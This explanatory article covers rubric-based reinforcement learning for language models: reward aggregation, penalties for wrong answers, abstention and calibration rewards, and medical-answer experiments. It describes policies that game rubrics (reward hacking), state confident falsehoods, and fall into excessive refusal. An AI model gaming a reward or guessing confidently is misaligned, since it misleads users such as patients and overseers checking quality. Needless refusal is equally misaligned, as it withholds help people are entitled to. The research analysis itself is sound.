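# How rubric rewards fail: credit for wrong answers, criteria tied to phrasing, and noisy judging

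## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on questions whose answers no program can check. For each question, an expert or another language model writes a list of criteria for a good answer. A judge model then decides which criteria an answer meets. The weighted share of criteria met is the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Most of the published work concerns medical advice, science, writing and general conversation. In 2025 and 2026, researchers reported large gains from the method, and also cases in which the reward rose while the answers got worse.

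Researchers call the list a rubric and the model being trained the policy. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational testing and defines them as structured sets of explicit criteria for assessing what a model writes. Rubrics for training mostly take what the survey calls the atomic form, in which each criterion is a yes-or-no proposition. For example, the judge decides whether an answer names a drug's side effects, not how well it does so. Each criterion usually has a weight that sets how much it counts.

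### Why partial credit helps

In mathematics and programming, software can check answers automatically by comparing a final number with the known solution or running code against its tests. Reinforcement learning on these pass-or-fail rewards produced much of the recent progress in reasoning models. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned model of quality, so developers can train for longer with less risk. No fixed rule can grade answers to a patient's question about a swollen ankle. A good reply has to be accurate, mention the warning signs and make sense to the patient, and several quite different replies might do all of that.

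A rubric replaces one broad question, such as asking a judge model for a mark out of ten, with many narrow ones. Wolfe notes that judges asked for a single mark tend to favor long answers and answers they generated themselves, and that they grade poorly on problems they cannot solve. When the judge rules on each criterion separately, a person can later see which criteria earned the points.

The other reason for using rubrics lies in the training algorithm. The usual choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer receives an advantage:

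advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Advantages depend only on reward differences within the group, so if every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often all the answers in a group get the same reward, and so give no signal, when the reward is all-or-nothing. If each of the G answers in a group passes independently with probability p, all of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. For a hard prompt with p = 0.1 and a group of eight, the first probability is negligible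 and the second is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. So about 43 percent of such groups give no signal, even though hard prompts are the ones the policy most needs to learn from.

The effect also appears in a real task, in which a small model rewrites search queries for a document retriever. With a hit-or-miss reward, rewards differed within only 6.5 percent of groups. A graded reward, which combined a finer retrieval score with a rubric based on expert judgments, raised that share to about 44 percent. Most of the rise came from the retrieval score, which reached 41.4 percent without the rubric. Yet the policy trained on that score alone put the right document in the top three results 71.94 percent of the time, compared with 71.91 percent for the original question with no rewriting. Adding the rubric raised this to 74 percent at best. Graded rewards thus give the model more differences to learn from,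 but whether its results improve depends on what the grades measure.

Even with partial credit, more answers can also end up with the same score as training continues. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), an experiment on medical question answering, the rate of exact ties in reward rose from 2.80 percent in the first pass through the data to 7.73 percent in the third. By then, 85 percent of the ties were between answers with full marks.

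### One training step

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the recipe that later work follows or modifies. Before training, a strong language model receives a question together with a reference answer and writes a rubric for it. It also labels each criterion as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, the last of these being a common mistake. The training loop then goes as follows:

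1. The policy receives the question and samples 16 answers.
2. The judge compares each answer with each criterion and returns 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not.
3. A weighted sum turns the verdicts on each answer into one reward.
4. GRPO turns the 16 rewards into 16 advantages and updates the policy.

The weighted sum in the third step is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

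where c₁ is the verdict on the first criterion, w₁ is its weight, and k is the number of criteria. Division by the total weight puts every prompt on the same scale from 0 to 1, however long its rubric. This is an additive reward: each criterion pays separately, whatever happens to the others.

Gunjal and colleagues handle penalties by wording pitfall criteria positively, so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead uses negative weights, includes only the positive weights in the formula's denominator, and then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

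In the fourth step, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, as Bansal and colleagues note. An update that reinforces a good explanation therefore also reinforces any mistake in the next sentence.

One question in the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria, and one of them, labeled Essential, requires the safe dose. In training with the weighted sum, an Essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an Important one 0.7, an Optional one 0.3 and a Pitfall 0.9, so the safe dose counts for 1.0 of 5.3 points, or about 19 percent. The model that wrote the rubric was told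 that an answer is invalid if it misses an Essential criterion, but under the weighted sum an answer without the safe dose can still earn the other 81 percent.

Aggregation is the rule that combines many verdicts into one reward. Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation and compare it with implicit aggregation. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric at once and returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge may conclude that an unsafe dose ruins an otherwise complete answer, but it is not required to, and a single rating does not show how much each criterion counted.

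### The gains

Gunjal and colleagues built two training sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science, and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on ratings from 1 to 10 that the judge gave without a rubric. Implicit aggregation beat these ratings by up to 31 percent, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench, and by 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its lead was much smaller when the judge it was compared with had a reference answer. Explicit aggregation also improved on the untrained model but did somewhat worse than implicit aggregation, and Gunjal and colleagues warn that fixed weighted sums can be brittle.

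In a further experiment they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Machine-written rubrics thus did about as well as human ones, as long as the model writing them could see a good answer. This matters for cost because few projects can pay physicians to write criteria for tens of thousands of prompts. Rubrics also made weak judges more useful. When a 7-billion-parameter model was the judge during training, the score was 26.7 percent with rubrics and 22.0 percent without them.

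The gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence than the larger gain on HealthBench. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so a policy that had only learned what this judge scores highly would also have done well. GPQA-Diamond uses multiple-choice questions with fixed answers, so the gain there depends little on how a judge grades.

Removing the importance labels or the pitfalls, two parts of a rubric that ought to prevent trouble, did not hurt the policy. It scored 38.8 percent without the labels and 37.2 percent with them, and 37.2 percent with or without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a model writing a rubric has difficulty predicting the mistakes a policy will make.

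### HealthBench and RubricHub

Most of the rubrics in the experiments on failure come from two collections. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 clinical conversations and about 48,000 criteria, all written by physicians. Each conversation has its own criteria, which can add or subtract points. Researchers use HealthBench mainly for testing models and sometimes, as above, for training them. It also has a separate set of criteria based on physician consensus, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps out of training to check whether a rising score reflects better answers.

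RubricHub is larger, and its rubrics come from machines. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, describe a collection of roughly 110,000 prompts with rubrics, of which medicine and science make up 27.1 percent each, followed by instruction following, writing and chat. The rubrics come about in three stages:

- A language model drafts criteria from the question and a reference answer, under a set of general principles for good rubrics.
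- Drafts from several models, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, go into one pool, and a model merges the duplicates.
- A model compares two strong answers and writes harder criteria that might separate an excellent answer from an exceptional one.

The last stage is meant to prevent ties at the top of the scale. It also makes the rubrics long, with an average of more than 30 criteria per prompt in medicine and writing. In one sample prompt, a patient's foot turns red when it touches the floor, some weeks after ankle surgery. A response earns 10 points for giving the most likely explanation, 10 for listing urgent warning signs, 6 for calm reassurance, and 5 for saying that physical therapy will help the circulation.

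Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base first on answers that had scored well on such rubrics and then with the rubrics as rewards. The model's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5, a far stronger model in general. This is a striking success for the method, but it also raises the question of how much a HealthBench score reflects good medicine rather than skill at satisfying lists of criteria.

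They trained without penalties because rubrics with only positive weights gave better results than rubrics with penalties (66.2 against 63.2 on HealthBench), which they attribute to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. Without penalties, a false statement lowers an answer's score only if it makes the answer miss a criterion it would otherwise have met. Other groups have since reused the collection. For example, *RISE-RL* (2026) draws 86,355 prompts from four of the collection's domains and has a judge rule on each criterion independently.

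### A question about a dose

An additive reward can rank answers badly even when the judge makes no mistakes. In an invented example, a patient asks what dose of a drug to take. The rubric has five criteria with a total weight of 12, and the policy samples three answers. The first is thorough and well organized but gives the wrong dose. The second gives only the correct dose. The third is short and tidy, but it declines to name a dose and refers the patient to a doctor.

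| Criterion (weight) | Thorough, wrong dose | Terse, correct dose | Declines, refers to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose (5) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Drug class (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Side effects (2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Advice to see a doctor (2) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clear layout (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **7/12** | **5/12** | **3/12** |
| **Advantage** | **+1.22** | **0** | **−1.22** |

The mean reward is 5/12 and the standard deviation is about 1.63/12, which gives the advantages in the last row. The update makes the thorough answer more likely, even though its dose is wrong. It neither encourages nor discourages the correct answer, and it makes the answer that admitted it could not give the dose less likely. Checking only whether the dose was correct would have given the correct answer an advantage of +1.41 and each of the others −0.71.

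Adding a better answer to the group helps only partly. Suppose a fourth sample meets all five criteria, scores 12/12, and gets the largest advantage, +1.57. The thorough wrong answer still has an advantage slightly above zero, at +0.07, while the terse correct one falls to −0.52. A modest change in weights doesn't help either, because the correct dose would have to weigh more than 7, the sum of all the other criteria, for the terse correct answer to outscore the thorough wrong one. A rubric with 30 criteria would need an even larger weight on the one that matters.

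A single bad ranking does little harm, but training repeats the comparison many thousands of times, and each time pushes the policy toward whatever earns points most easily. The result is called reward hacking, in which the policy earns a higher reward while moving away from the quality that the reward's designers wanted to measure. The term does not imply that the model intends this.

*ConRub-Med* may offer a small example of higher training rewards accompanying worse test results. Yes-or-no scoring produced higher training rewards than a scheme that subtracts points for incorrect content (0.780 to 0.802, against 0.751 to 0.753). With the same rubrics, however, it produced a lower average on medical tests (49.26 against 51.51). The training rewards are not strictly comparable because only one scheme subtracts points, so the difference in test averages is more informative.

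### Three sources of error

The problem in the dose example came from the aggregation, which let three easy items and a tidy layout outweigh the dose, even though the criteria were sensible and the verdicts correct. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the effect of aggregation in isolation and finds that aggregating the same criteria differently recovers part of the quality that medical answers lose in training.

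The criteria can be at fault instead. Suppose the first criterion were only that the answer "states a dose." The thorough wrong answer would then score 12/12, and no rule for combining the verdicts could correct this, because none of the verdicts would reflect the error. A presence criterion gives credit when something appears in the answer, whether or not it is correct.

The verdicts can also be wrong. A judge might accept the incorrect dose because a confident explanation surrounds it, or give different verdicts on "clear layout" when it rereads the same answer. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the quality of a rubric and how faithfully the judge applies it as separate problems.

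The training reward can rise whichever of these three has gone wrong, so an experimenter can't identify the problem from the reward alone. They have to change one of the three while holding the other two fixed, or use a measure of quality that wasn't used in training.

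## A confident guess against an admission of ignorance

In the dose example, the thorough answer with the wrong dose earned 7/12, and the answer that declined to name a dose earned 3/12. Suppose now that the policy does not know the dose but can guess, and let p be the chance that its guess is right. A thorough answer earns 1 with the right dose and 7/12 with a wrong one, so on average a guess earns

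p × 1 + (1 − p) × 7/12 = 7/12 + 5p/12

Declining earns 3/12 in every case. Guessing therefore pays better even at p = 0, when the answer is certain to be wrong.

Part of this gap arises because the declining answer contained so little. A fuller one could give the drug class, the side effects and the advice to see a doctor, and omit only the dose. It would earn 7/12, the same as the thorough wrong answer, because the rubric scores a wrong dose the same as a missing one. A guess would then earn 5p/12 more on average than declining, so any chance of being right would make guessing the better choice.

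Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove the same point for right-or-wrong grading. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, including "I don't know", then abstaining never maximizes the expected score. They argue that this is one reason language models still state plausible falsehoods after training. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, whose judges apply a ten-point rubric to answers in real user chats. Under its instructions, a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6 points, and an answer that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4. Judging from these instructions alone, an admission of ignorance would probably fall in the lower band. A later version of the argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating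 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

### Rubrics that favor assertive answers

A rubric's criteria can also discourage a model from expressing doubt. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot AI's language model, lists the general criteria that the model used to critique answers during reinforcement learning. One asks for "a single, well-defined answer" when the user expects a choice. The rules also prohibit disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong" because, according to the report, such phrases often add no information. The report warns that the framework "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even when the question is ambiguous, and that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty as a result. It doesn't measure this effect, so the warning is the rule writers' prediction, based on the wording of the rules.

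*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a stress test of machine-written rubrics, has a more direct example. One question includes an item on prophylaxis for which no trials exist. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gives full credit for "0.0%", on the reasoning that no trials imply zero probability. The criterion itself is wrong, because missing evidence does not establish a zero, and it scores an answer that invents the figure above one that reports the lack of evidence. The example covers only how a rubric grades answers, not what a policy learned from it.

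Developers can check before training whether a rubric favors confident wrong answers over answers that don't commit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) constructs two kinds of test answer that are useful for this check, some that discuss the method but avoid the final answer and others that confidently give a plausible wrong one. If a rubric gives the confidently wrong answers more points, training on it is likely to produce more of them.

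### How large a penalty has to be

An obvious repair is to subtract m points for a wrong dose. With the clipping that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses, the thorough wrong answer then earns (7 − m)/12, or zero once m reaches 7. A penalty of 4 reduces its reward to 3/12, the same as the short declining answer. With a penalty of 7, a guess that is right with probability p earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so its average reward is p. Guessing therefore still earns more on average than declining whenever p exceeds 25 percent.

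A larger penalty cannot raise that threshold, because clipping sets every negative score to zero. A policy with only a 30 percent chance of naming the right dose would still gain by guessing.

The threshold can rise further if an answer instead earns credit for avoiding the mistake, as in the training by Gunjal and colleagues and in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026). Suppose that avoiding a wrong dose is worth 13 points. The total weight rises from 12 to 25, and the rewards become:

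- **Full correct answer:** (12 + 13)/25 = 1
- **Thorough answer with a wrong dose:** 7/25 = 0.28
- **Declining:** (3 + 13)/25 = 0.64

A guess now earns p + 0.28(1 − p), or 0.28 + 0.72p, on average. It beats 0.64 only if p is greater than 0.36/0.72, or 50 percent. For any penalty m of 4 or more, the same steps give a threshold of (m − 4)/(m + 5).

| Penalty weight | Wrong dose, clipped | Guessing pays above, clipped | Wrong dose, credit for avoiding | Declining, credit for avoiding | Guessing pays above, credit for avoiding |
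|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | any chance | 0.58 | 0.25 | any chance |
| 2 | 0.42 | any chance | 0.50 | 0.36 | any chance |
| 7 | 0 | 25% | 0.37 | 0.53 | 25% |
| 13 | 0 | 25% | 0.28 | 0.64 | 50% |
| 31 | 0 | 25% | 0.16 | 0.79 | 75% |

Subtracting the penalty without clipping gives the same thresholds. At a weight of 13, the wrong answer would earn −6/12, and the average of that and 1 is 3/12, the same as declining earns. GRPO would also compute the same advantages, because the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant shift and scale. So the 25 percent limit comes only from the clipping.

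The weights in the table follow from a rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for exams. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the test-taker should answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points for 75 percent (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90 percent. In the dose example, a full correct answer earns 9 points more than declining. A mistake must therefore score 9, 27 or 81 points below declining, which requires penalty weights of 13, 31 and 85. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the threshold in the prompt, so that the model can adjust its caution.

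Penalties in actual rubrics are much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write rubrics, and their instructions allowed up to 5 points for an essential criterion but only −1 or −2 for a pitfall. In the dose example, a penalty of 2 would let guessing score higher on average than admitting ignorance, however small the chance of being right. The fixed weights they used in training, 0.9 for a pitfall and 1.0 for an essential criterion, correspond to a penalty of 4.5 in this example, so guessing would score higher whenever the chance of being right exceeded about 5 percent. Criteria that check for errors are also rare. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies 90.2 percent of the rubric criteria it analyzes as rewards for including something.

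*V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a veto instead, so a confirmed pitfall cancels all credit for the final answer and for the positive criteria. In the dose example, the veto would give the wrong answer zero and bring back the limit of 25 percent. The veto does not lower the score below zero, which is necessary for a threshold above 25 percent as long as declining earns only 3/12.

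Large penalties also magnify the judge's mistakes, which is a practical reason to be cautious with them. If the penalty has a weight of 13 and the judge marks a correct dose as wrong, the full answer's reward falls from 1 to 0.28, well below the 0.64 for declining. Frequent mistakes of this kind would teach the policy to decline questions it can answer. Li and colleagues, who trained without penalties, suspected that their own judge made such mistakes.

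### Training a policy to abstain

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested what happens when abstaining scores higher than a mistake. They used GRPO to train two small open models on factual questions with known answers. A two-valued reward gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention. A three-valued reward differed only in giving 0 for an abstention. By the argument above, answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 50 percent.

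The table shows their averages over four sets of test questions, without retrieved documents. The share of abstentions is 100% minus the shares of correct and wrong answers.

| Model | Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | None (prompting only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Two-valued | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
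| Qwen2.5-7B | None (prompting only) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Two-valued | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The two-valued reward made both models more accurate, but it also increased their errors and removed nearly all their abstentions. With the three-valued reward, Llama's accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the two-valued reward, and its error rate was 42.8 points lower. Qwen's accuracy was 10 points lower and its error rate 57.7 points lower. These separate rates are more informative than the "truthfulness" score that Wei and colleagues emphasize. That score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the quantity that the three-valued reward trains the model to increase.

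The reward has this effect even if the policy can't accurately estimate its own chances. An abstention earns 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative, which happens whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones. The sampled answers thus give a rough estimate of p. Over many questions, the policy can learn which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) cautions that the threshold describes an ideal policy, while a trained one may generalize badly or estimate its own uncertainty poorly. The Qwen results on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, are consistent with this warning. After training with the three-valued reward, the model answered 3.6 percent of the questions correctly and 5.3 percent incorrectly, and abstained on the other 91 percent. Even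 with so many abstentions, it was right on only about 40 percent of the questions it answered.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards abstaining even more. On short questions, a correct answer and a statement of uncertainty both earn 1, and a wrong answer earns 0. A policy that maximized this reward alone would abstain whenever it was less than certain. In the experiment, though, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2 percent of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and on 27.5 percent of the science questions in GPQA. Its accuracy fell by less than 15 percent in relative terms. According to the paper, the easiest way to raise the reward while changing the model little is to keep confident correct answers and replace uncertain ones with abstentions. If so, the model's tendency to stay near its starting point kept it from abstaining more, and longer or more aggressive training might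 weaken that limit.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Abstaining is a blunt way to express doubt, because a policy that thinks an answer 40 percent likely might help the user more by giving it along with that figure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to do this with a method that they call RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

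c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1, while a wrong answer given with no confidence earns 0.

Two short steps show why honesty is the best strategy under this reward. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is

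p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

and this is largest when q = p. Substituting p for q gives p². Since p² increases with p, the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, and it gains nothing by giving a deliberately bad answer that it can label with perfect accuracy.

The logarithmic score, another standard measure of calibration, lacks this property because it penalizes confident mistakes without limit. If it replaces the Brier score, an honest guess with a 50 percent chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0, so the policy would earn more by giving that answer than by making the honest guess.

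Something like this seems to have happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Two reward schemes, labeled "Log Loss" and "Brier Score", left models with accuracies of 0.08 and 0.55 percent. Their calibration errors were below 1 percent because both accuracy and stated confidence were close to zero, so good calibration alone doesn't show that a model is useful. Another scheme in the same comparison reached 72.45 percent accuracy with a calibration error of about 6 percent.

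Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They graded answers by exact string match with the reference. RLCR and ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness reached similar accuracy, 62.1 and 63.0 percent. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.03 with RLCR, 0.37 with ordinary training and 0.53 for the untrained model.

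On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21 after RLCR, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 after ordinary training. A gap of 0.21 is still large for anyone acting on the stated confidence.

Later attempts have been less successful. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied a similar reward to Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81, though the paper notes that the runs were only lightly tuned. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests a possible cause. In this kind of training, a model learns only from the confidence values it samples, and a model that almost always states about 90 percent rarely produces a lower value for the reward to reinforce.

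*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies agents that use tools, raises a different objection. A correct answer with zero stated confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with zero confidence, so the worst correct answer scores no higher than the best wrong one. The paper tries reducing the weight of the Brier term to one third, which guarantees every correct answer a reward of at least 2/3. It also proposes a separate reward with a strict margin between correct and wrong answers.

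None of these training experiments used a rubric. They graded short answers, such as solutions to mathematical problems, that one comparison can mark right or wrong. A long medical answer makes many claims, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the simplest extension is to count the whole answer as an error if it contains any falsehood. But an answer with 20 independent claims, each 97 percent likely to be true, is entirely correct only 54 percent of the time, so this reward would favor short answers or no answer at all. A rubric could instead apply the three-valued reward to the answer's most important claim, such as the dose, and leave the other criteria as they are. That seems reasonable, but the results on short questions do not show that it would work.

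### Refusal and hedging

Rewarding abstention can also make a model abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) trained models on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and reports that fixed rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer pushed the policy into an "abstention trap". Early in training, most sampled answers are wrong, so abstentions get positive advantages before the policy has found many correct answers. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and the policy gets no signal to start answering again.

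Wei and colleagues used the same three values without such a collapse. Starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because their Qwen model gave nearly three wrong answers for each correct one on the test questions before training and still answered almost a third of them afterwards. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) derives the collapse mathematically and argues that it can also disable the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. It proposes a fix similar to RLCR, in which the policy keeps answering and reports its confidence instead of choosing whether to abstain, but adds the condition that correctness must weigh more than calibration.

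*CalibraRL* (2026) keeps abstention as an option but varies its reward. It uses each group of responses to a question to estimate how often the policy answers correctly, then rewards abstaining more when answers are unreliable and less when they are reliable. This discourages refusals on questions the policy can answer. By default, however, a group made up entirely of abstentions still gives no training signal, so the method does not by itself get a policy that has stopped answering to start again.

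These experiments document excessive refusal. Routine hedging is a separate danger, and the dose example shows how training on a rubric could produce it. If the rubric also gave 2 points for acknowledging uncertainty, the total would rise to 14. A full correct answer would earn 14/14 with a disclaimer and 12/14 without one. With the disclaimer, the thorough wrong answer would earn 9/14 and the short declining answer 5/14. The disclaimer adds 2 points to any answer, whether or not there is any doubt, and the wrong answer still outscores the one that declined. GRPO would reinforce the disclaimer, and once all the answers included it, the criterion would no longer affect their advantages.

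The rules against hedging in *Kimi K2* discourage such empty disclaimers, but they also discourage warranted ones. *MetaRubric* (2026) instructs its reference judges to reward neither "generic reassurance" nor "unsupported certainty", but leaves each judge to decide when doubt is warranted.

RLCR penalizes unnecessary doubt. A correct answer given with 50 percent confidence earns 0.75 instead of the 1 it would earn with full confidence, while a wrong answer scores 0.75 higher at 50 percent confidence than at full confidence. A rubric could imitate this by awarding 2 points for a disclaimer about the dose when the dose is wrong and deducting 2 when it is right. If p is the probability that the policy has the dose right, the disclaimer would add 2(1 − p) − 2p points on average, so it would raise the expected score only when p is below one half.

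## Medical answers that gain points and miss the emergency

Penalties for false claims don't catch a medical answer that contains none but advises urgent care too late or not at all. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* studies answers like this that still score well on a rubric. It attributes their scores to the additive reward, which lets an answer that fails the decisive criterion make up the points by meeting easier ones.

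Real rubrics offer many opportunities to gain points while missing the emergency. One question in the medical training data comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. An answer earns 10 points for listing concrete urgent warning signs and 8 for repeating the patient's own statement that the pain followed a car accident.

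### Equal pay for unequal difficulty

If all weights are positive, the expected additive reward is the weighted average of the policy's probabilities of meeting each criterion. Raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 adds 0.1 times that criterion's share of the total weight, however hard the criterion is to meet. With equal weights, a correct triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care, and where) adds as much reward as a reminder to drink fluids. A small model can already write the reminder but cannot reliably do the clinical reasoning that triage requires, so the easiest way for it to raise its reward is to add reminders.

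GRPO probably strengthens this tendency. If the policy gets the triage right 5 percent of the time, about 66 percent of groups of eight answers contain no correct decision, so the triage criterion gives no signal in those groups. If a reminder appears in half of all answers, more than 99 percent of groups contain some answers with it and some without, so its criterion almost always gives a signal. The paper presents its reasoning as an argument about the objective, not about where the optimizer will converge, and none of this proves that training must end badly.

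Criteria with equal weights can also differ in how much they affect the reward. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet it minus the average for answers that do not. A criterion's influence on the reward is its weight times this gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge and yes-or-no verdicts, the gain averaged about 0.71, where a perfect judge's gain would be 1, and it differed considerably between criteria. If judges recognize a named symptom more reliably than a sound triage decision, naming the symptom earns more reward at equal weight, as well as being easier. Fan and colleagues did not test that case. They found that equalizing the gains barely changed how often yes-or-no verdicts ranked a whole group correctly, so unequal gains do not by themselves explain bad rankings.

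### Two scores that move apart

The experiment trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO on RubricHub's medical questions. Each of the 300 training steps used 64 questions, with eight sampled answers per question. ByteDance's Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the trained models. Each main result is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

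DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave every policy two scores out of 100. Rubric coverage uses HealthBench's criteria for each individual conversation. The paper treats this score as the quantity that training optimizes, but the training rubrics came from RubricHub, so it actually measures performance on rubrics of the same kind. Appropriateness uses HealthBench's consensus criteria. Physicians wrote both sets, so the scores differ in what the criteria assess, not in who wrote them.

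The 34 consensus criteria each apply to many conversations and cover matters such as emergency referral, asking for missing context and responding sensibly under uncertainty. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 physician judgments on these criteria and found that physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases, with rates of 25.8 percent for emergency referrals and 30.0 percent for seeking context. *RubricsTree* (2026), which uses the criteria as a training reward, therefore overstates the agreement when it describes them as "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters". Physicians may agree on what a good answer does and still disagree on whether a particular answer does it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the physicians' labels almost as well as other physicians did, with a balanced F1 (a measure of agreement that counts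 both verdicts equally) of 0.62, against 0.65 for physicians. Small differences in appropriateness therefore mean little, but the main result is larger.

Additive training raised Qwen3-4B's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Qwen3-8B's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the experimenters repeated the smaller model's training, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8. Judges given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had found earlier.

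The loss appears smaller on exam questions, which are scored without a rubric. The 4B model's score on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, fell from 65.2 to 62.6. NAVER's *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites a larger drop in *ConRub-Med*. There, rubric training raised Qwen3-32B's score on the hard subset of HealthBench from 9.46 to 33.17, but its accuracy on MedXpertQA, another exam set, fell from 22.41 to 17.55. NAVER trained separate specialist models for exams and consultations, then merged them, and the merged model improved on HealthBench without losing exam accuracy.

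### "My baby has a fever"

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Whether this is an emergency depends on facts the parent left out, such as the baby's age. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) counts 453 emergency-related conversations in HealthBench that physicians could assign to one category. In 139 the user needs emergency care, in 134 they do not, and in 180 it depends on something the user has not said.

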